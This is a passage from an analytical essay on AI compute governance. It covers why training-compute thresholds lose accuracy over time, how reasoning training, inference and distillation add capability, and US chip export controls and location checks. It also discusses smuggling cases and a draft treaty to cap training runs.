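10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP

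EU negotiators agreed on their threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. If the eight-month rate has held since, an ability that needed 10^25 then would now need about 4.4 × 10^23, less than a twentieth as much.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's was a guess. Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running models at a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and then tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Because their figure is based on running models, it is only indirect evidence about training.

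An experiment published in September 2026 gives a slower rate of efficiency gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the gains multiply, training became 44 times more efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times more efficient each year.

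Scale may explain part of the gap. Many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a new design that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. Estimates based on the leading models would then exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. That would strengthen the case for compute thresholds, though Patel and Han used only public methods, and the leading companies keep their best ones secret.

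### The jump in OpenAI's pre-training

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pre-training and before any later tuning. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same quantity as loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use it when they set shared safety standards.

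METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the log-perplexity, a measure of loss, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. All were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with fixed methods, progress should slow as loss falls, unless compute grows much faster than before.

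The curve doesn't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. A compute threshold should catch the new models if OpenAI simply used far more compute, but if it found much better methods, the threshold is going out of date faster than the eight-month estimate implies. gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation that involves both in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and used computing capacity it already had. If this is right, the steep section partly reflects a company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it far into the future.

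There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. Broad capability indices show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer answers.

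The flat part of the curve may be a bigger problem for regulators than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that pre-training loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so most of the improvement must have come from what the company did after pre-training.

### A FLOP of reasoning training

Much of it was reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts problems, a grader marks the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful lines of thought more likely. This teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering.

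Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team that a FLOP spent on reasoning training can add much more ability than a FLOP of further pre-training. Its main example compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the GPQA-diamond science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

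These are estimates, because OpenAI has published neither figure. The comparison also mixes two causes, since o1-high had extra training and also ran longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a US mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

EU law counts compute used for reasoning training, but it counts every FLOP equally. A company could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 10% for reasoning training and stay under the threshold at 9.9 × 10^24. Another could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone and exceed the threshold with a weaker model.

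A limit on pre-training loss would have a similar gap. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and its reasoning successor o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, adds that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

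Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Each year's growth in training compute therefore came with a larger gain in capability than before.

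Part of this problem may shrink as reasoning training uses more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast cannot last long, but it could bring reasoning training to more than half of total training compute. By then, most of the reasoning gains available for little compute would be used up, and a company that wanted more would have to use enough compute to noticeably raise the total.

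### Computation when the model runs

A model's ability can improve after training stops, even though its training compute doesn't change. The developer or user can let the model think longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

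This helps most when checking an answer is easy. Hacking is often like that, because an exploit either works or it doesn't.

The computation involved is tiny compared with training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP, about a five-millionth of the model's training compute. Adding this to the training total would barely change it, so a regulator could not fix the problem by counting this computation too.

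Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU, UK and 2023 US schemes all ignore inference compute. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that compensates by using more compute at inference. The amount of training compute that inference can replace must vary greatly from task to task, and repeated attempts don't help a model that has no chance of success.

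Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to files and other programs and makes them far better at programming without additional training.

Capability testers have the same difficulty, because the score depends on how much they spend. Some testers raise the token limit until the score stops improving, but METR (2026) points out that this fails for a model whose score never levels off. A tester can instead fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. That figure could be more informative to a regulator than a score alone, because it indicates who could afford to use the capability.

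Inference does limit misuse in one way, because the user pays for it again with every task. But if prices keep falling at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a student model also learns from a teacher model, often from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. This gives the student more information, so it needs less training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. The EU's count of the student's compute excludes the teacher's training, which is usually by far the largest computation involved.

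Meta provided a clear case in April 2025 with its Llama 4 models. It trained the small and medium models partly by distillation from a much larger one, Behemoth, while Behemoth itself was still in training. By Meta's figures, the medium model, Maverick, used 17 billion parameters per token and about 22 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Behemoth, Maverick's teacher, used 288 billion parameters per token and at least 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the EU threshold. Maverick's own training compute is well below the threshold and less than a twentieth of Behemoth's. Nobody has shown that Maverick is dangerous, so the example only shows how large the accounting gap can be in practice.

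A regulator that monitors large models still gets some warning about smaller models distilled from them, because the large model has to be trained first. The warning is less useful if the smaller model belongs to a different company or if its developer publishes the weights.

Developers can also use distillation and more inference compute to avoid a threshold on purpose. Ansari cites research that describes a few other methods, most of which build on existing models instead of starting from scratch. None of these methods requires false reporting, and developers already use many of them to save money, so an official would find it hard to tell whether a developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

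### ESM3 and specialised biological models

ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, works with proteins, unlike the language models discussed so far. Given part of a protein's sequence, its shape or keywords for its function, the model fills in the rest, so scientists can use it to design new proteins. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and a small version with 1.4 billion is available to download.

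*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3 as strictly as the most advanced language models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They look for a way to bring the model under the AI Act and conclude that it is not meaningfully regulated currently.

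Whatever its training compute, a model must count as general-purpose before it can be in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission's guidelines tie that to generating language. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them involve proteins. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 by decision. They would also like it to revise the guidelines. An amendment to the Act could remove the general-purpose requirement for dangerous specialised models.

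Their legal analysis is convincing, but their evidence about the model itself has a serious mistake. They focus on the small downloadable version because it is the easiest to misuse, and state that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's 10^23 criterion. That figure belongs to the large version. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, gives more than 10^24 FLOP together with 98 billion parameters. The small model's page, EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, lists 771 billion tokens of training data. One pass through all of it would take:

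6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed more than 15 passes to reach even 10^23, and about 165 to reach the figure Qureshi and colleagues give.

The small model is also much weaker than the larger versions. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes 2025) reports a test in which models had to design proteins that hold certain building blocks in exact positions. With 128 tries per problem and after additional tuning, the small model solved 19% of the problems, the 7-billion-parameter version 37% and the largest 66%. RFDiffusion, an earlier protein-design tool from another group, solved 48%. The three versions have the same core functions, as Qureshi and colleagues say, but differ widely in how well they perform them. EvolutionaryScale also removed data about viruses from the small model's training,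 along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents.

Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and not tested by measurement. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. So the case against the downloadable ESM3 is weak, though there is a better case for some kind of rule covering the largest version.

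The revoked US order would have handled this better, because its biological threshold of 10^23 would have covered the large ESM3 and very probably excluded the small one. Within this family, compute separates the strong model from the weak one quite well, provided the threshold suits the field.

That threshold would need revising too. The model card for *ESMC 6B*, a newer protein model in the same series, lists its training compute as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of what the large ESM3 used. Its developers have used it to build a tool for predicting protein structure that they describe as state-of-the-art. The two models do different jobs, so comparing their compute is an imperfect measure of progress, but a threshold set at the large ESM3's compute would have missed the newer model.

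### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models and so had a stake in the question. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, argues that data quality, tuning after pre-training and new architectures all change what a given amount of compute can produce.

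Hooker's most striking examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. These parameter counts overstate the difference in training compute, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore used only about five times the compute, despite having 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, though less strongly.

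Cohere also thought that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. Later that month, Meta released Llama 3.1, which exceeded the EU's threshold with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Her broader argument has held up better. Reasoning models, which first appeared two months later, improved through the kind of later-stage work she had said the thresholds undervalued. By January 2025 some critics went further. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall", which would have made laws based on pre-training look obsolete. OpenAI's 2026 figures are strong evidence against such a wall. Pre-training became one important source of progress among several, so a threshold that counts it still measures part of what makes models more capable.

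### Finding the frontier and marking a level of danger

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Epoch AI lists the weaknesses but still expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend". Companies with better methods can apply them to large runs as well as small ones, and usually do.

The leading model has usually been among those trained with the most compute, though not always the one trained with the most. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4.5 at a much larger scale than GPT-4o, yet o3 beat GPT-4.5 on difficult science and mathematics. Any sensible threshold would have covered OpenAI, which developed all three models.

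DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a harder case. Its base model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning added a fifth to that, as for R1-Zero, the total was about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Because o1 came first, the defenders' claim still holds, but o1 gave only a few months' warning.

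There is fairly good evidence that the models trained with the most compute are the first to reach new capabilities. But a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of danger over any period longer than a year or two, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

The compute needed for a given ability can soon fall far below what leading models use. Suppose an ability first appears in a leading model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the compute required for that ability halves every eight months, it will be 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. If leading training runs grow fivefold a year, they will by then use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 times as much. A compute threshold would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to keep covering models with the original ability, but rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to keep singling out leading models.

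The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much warning a frontier threshold provides. A developer who can afford a hundredth of the original compute has to wait for the required compute to halve 6.6 times, which takes about four and a half years. If the price of computing also halves every 2.1 years, the wait is closer to three and a half years. Governments could use that time to repair software or strengthen defences against disease. R1 shows that the wait can be much shorter when the new method is easy to copy, and publication or theft of the weights would end it immediately.

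## Export controls on AI chips

A training-compute trigger lets a company train a model of any size if it accepts the extra duties. Since October 2022 the United States has also limited which chips companies can sell to China. The main purpose is to keep Chinese companies from getting enough compute to build the most advanced models, for military or civilian use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls through the licensing system it already used for supercomputers.

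### Total processing performance

The central measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, can perform 148 trillion. The first rule set a performance limit of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. By this measure, the H100 reaches about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400.

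H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the limit, and the H20's is about half the limit. TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, which stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so its TPP is about the same.

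A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes. Both chips measure about 814 square millimetres:

H100: 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters for training because thousands of chips have to keep sharing results. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip until shortly before the rule, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

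Nvidia sold China the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Nvidia's specifications list a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second for both.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
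| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a chip with more than three times the TPP limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the base for R1, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the chips' slow links.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule. It dropped the link-speed condition and added performance density. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade-law summary, describes the changes as closing loopholes. From 17 November 2023, data-centre chips bound for China fell into these groups:

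| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence required, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which can then require a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which can then require a licence |

Without the density condition, a manufacturer could have sold small, efficient chips that each scored 4,700, and the buyer could have linked more of them together. With it, a chip that scores just under 4,800 escapes the strictest treatment only if its area exceeds:

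4,800 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 811 square millimetres

That is about the size of an H100, and close to the largest chip that current equipment can print in one piece. The seller can still offer a slow chip, but it has to use as much expensive silicon as a fast one.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2, so it fell outside every row of the table. It was poor for training but good for running a finished model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and with few users this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so if a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, one H20 could produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57, tokens per second. One H100 could produce at most about 48, even though the H20 has only 15% of its TPP.

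The old MTOPS limit on supercomputers had also ignored memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to correct this in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which controlled the fast memory used in AI chips as a separate item. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export even the H20.

### What US companies can sell to China now

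The government reversed course within months. In July 2025 it said it would license sales of the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Late that year President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It still presumes it will refuse applications for anything faster, including Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, which has a TPP of about 36,000. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example of a permitted chip, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government therefore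 seems to have set the limit to fit the products it had decided to allow, as it often did with the MTOPS limits.

The rule attaches several conditions:

- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the specifications.
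- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Only shipments from the United States qualify. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States first and incur a 25% tariff, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

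The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in July. By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to depend less on US technology. It issued its first import licences in August, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips, apparently up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland.

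Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then said it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other periods or has not yet booked them, or the count is too high.

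Congress may tighten the rules again. Political Wire reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of these bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

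### Smuggled chips

Prosecutions show how chips are smuggled. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with exporting about 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a front company in Florida. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in that scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

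In March 2026, prosecutors brought a larger case against three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that the three had helped divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth. The three also allegedly set up dummy servers to deceive auditors, a tactic similar to the use of dummy fuel that nuclear inspectors have long worried about.

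Court cases show only a minimum level of smuggling. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on scattered reports and on assumptions about how much smuggling went unseen. The *Financial Times* used a narrower method, examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people involved in the deals. It found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20.

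How much training the smuggled chips could support depends heavily on where in the range the true figure lies. Ten thousand H100s, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, would take about 110 days to match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for that model. A company with 140,000 H100s in one cluster, the median estimate, could match Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over 100 days. But smuggled chips are of different types and scattered among many buyers, so even the median number would not have given any one Chinese company a cluster of that size.

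Much of the recent suspicion about chip diversion concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. This remains an allegation, but if it is true, a single buyer could have handled a sizeable share of all diverted chips, and the estimates of diversion would depend heavily on what happened at a few companies.

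### Verifying a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills proposed for the defence package, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by the company, and signals the chip sends in reply to a ping.

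The ping method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of querying it, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so regulators would need servers fairly close to the chips, or many honest owners would fail the test.

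The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine. It also can't locate a chip that stops replying, which its owner may have smuggled, switched off or thrown away. Somebody would then have to check in person, as with a broken seal at a nuclear plant.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing.

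In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) raises a more basic objection to the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which a data centre could prepare for, and would give the department up to a year to require any mechanism. Rehman has no legal training, but the comparison with nuclear inspections is sound, and the Super Micro charges suggest that surprise matters for chips too.

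### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company could avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for their offices in other countries. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters of this rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian or Indonesian company could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

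An export control applies when a chip moves, so it does not stop a company in a restricted country from remotely using chips that were sold to a permitted buyer in a permitted country. The company can send in code and data, train a model and download the weights, which the control was supposed to keep it from obtaining. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described how INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Each company involved appeared to have acted legally.

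The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, closed much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

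Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. In H100s that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Only about 333 B200s reach the same total. At 36,000 each, the chips in Jakarta would come to about 83 million, or seven times the limit.

The threshold still allows a fair amount of training. At the speed Meta gets from its H100s, 758 of them perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would need a little over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. They could perform the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. The rule doesn't limit rental time, so a customer can exceed these totals by renting for longer.

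A customer might also split the work among several providers and stay under the limit at each, because the rule adds data centres together only if they are linked to work as one. As with the clusters that undermined the supercomputer limits, this suits work that divides easily, such as generating synthetic data or answering users' questions, better than training a single large model.

The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, even though no chip has moved. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has told customers they could face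 lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely than usual. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries. It also means the US government deals with companies it can easily question. The same rule formally cancelled the January 2025 rule, which was never enforced and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

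### Effects on Chinese models

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In the technical report for V3.2, which it released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Domestic chips had not made up for the shortage by then. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

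Chinese companies nonetheless kept producing models close to the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek's R1 came a few months after OpenAI's o1. Limited hardware had pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which it then published. Nvidia has argued that the controls mostly gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but James found that domestic chips had taken most of the Chinese market by August 2026, and Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests that it values this outcome.

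R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than people often assume. DeepSeek trained its base model on H800s, which the first rule allowed and the October 2023 revision banned. R1's success therefore partly reflects the gap in the first rule, and we can learn little from it about how a company would do with only the chips that the later rules allowed. A seven-month lag is also inconclusive, because it could result from the controls or from differences in money, staff and experience that would exist without them, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

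The controls have probably limited how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve more than they have limited the ability of their best models. Distillation and published methods help a company catch up with less compute, but they do little to help it answer a billion questions a day. By the test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers, the controls came too late to keep a model like R1 out of reach, because China's uncontrolled supply is far larger than the 758 H100s that could train it in five months. The controls can still hold back work that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place.

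### What the chips are used for

Like an inspector's count of chips, a chip control can limit how much computation a company does but does not show what the computation is for. The November rule nevertheless exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a threat to security. A data centre could switch the same chips from recommendations to training a language model within a day, and neither a TPP figure nor a location check would reveal the change. To enforce the exemption, officials have to rely on what data centres know and report about their customers, or get access to records of what the chips did.

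## Draft agreements that would count chips and cap training runs

Under export controls, officials rarely learn what a buyer does with its chips. Several proposed agreements would let inspectors find out, and would also limit how much training anyone may do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) suggested a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. A much more detailed draft came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they call their numbers best guesses.

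### The MIRI draft

The draft aims to postpone superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades. It would do this mainly by limiting training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
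| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the cap. The largest ESM3 protein model, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, would just exceed it, though the draft allows exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training because people have already downloaded many large models, and those copies cannot be recalled. That limit would prevent major upgrades to those models, but it wouldn't stop people from removing their trained refusals, which takes far less compute.

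A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give the technical body its code, its data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from both countries would check on site that the run used only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

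The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, and would have to update it every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

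Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. With 8-bit numbers, at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

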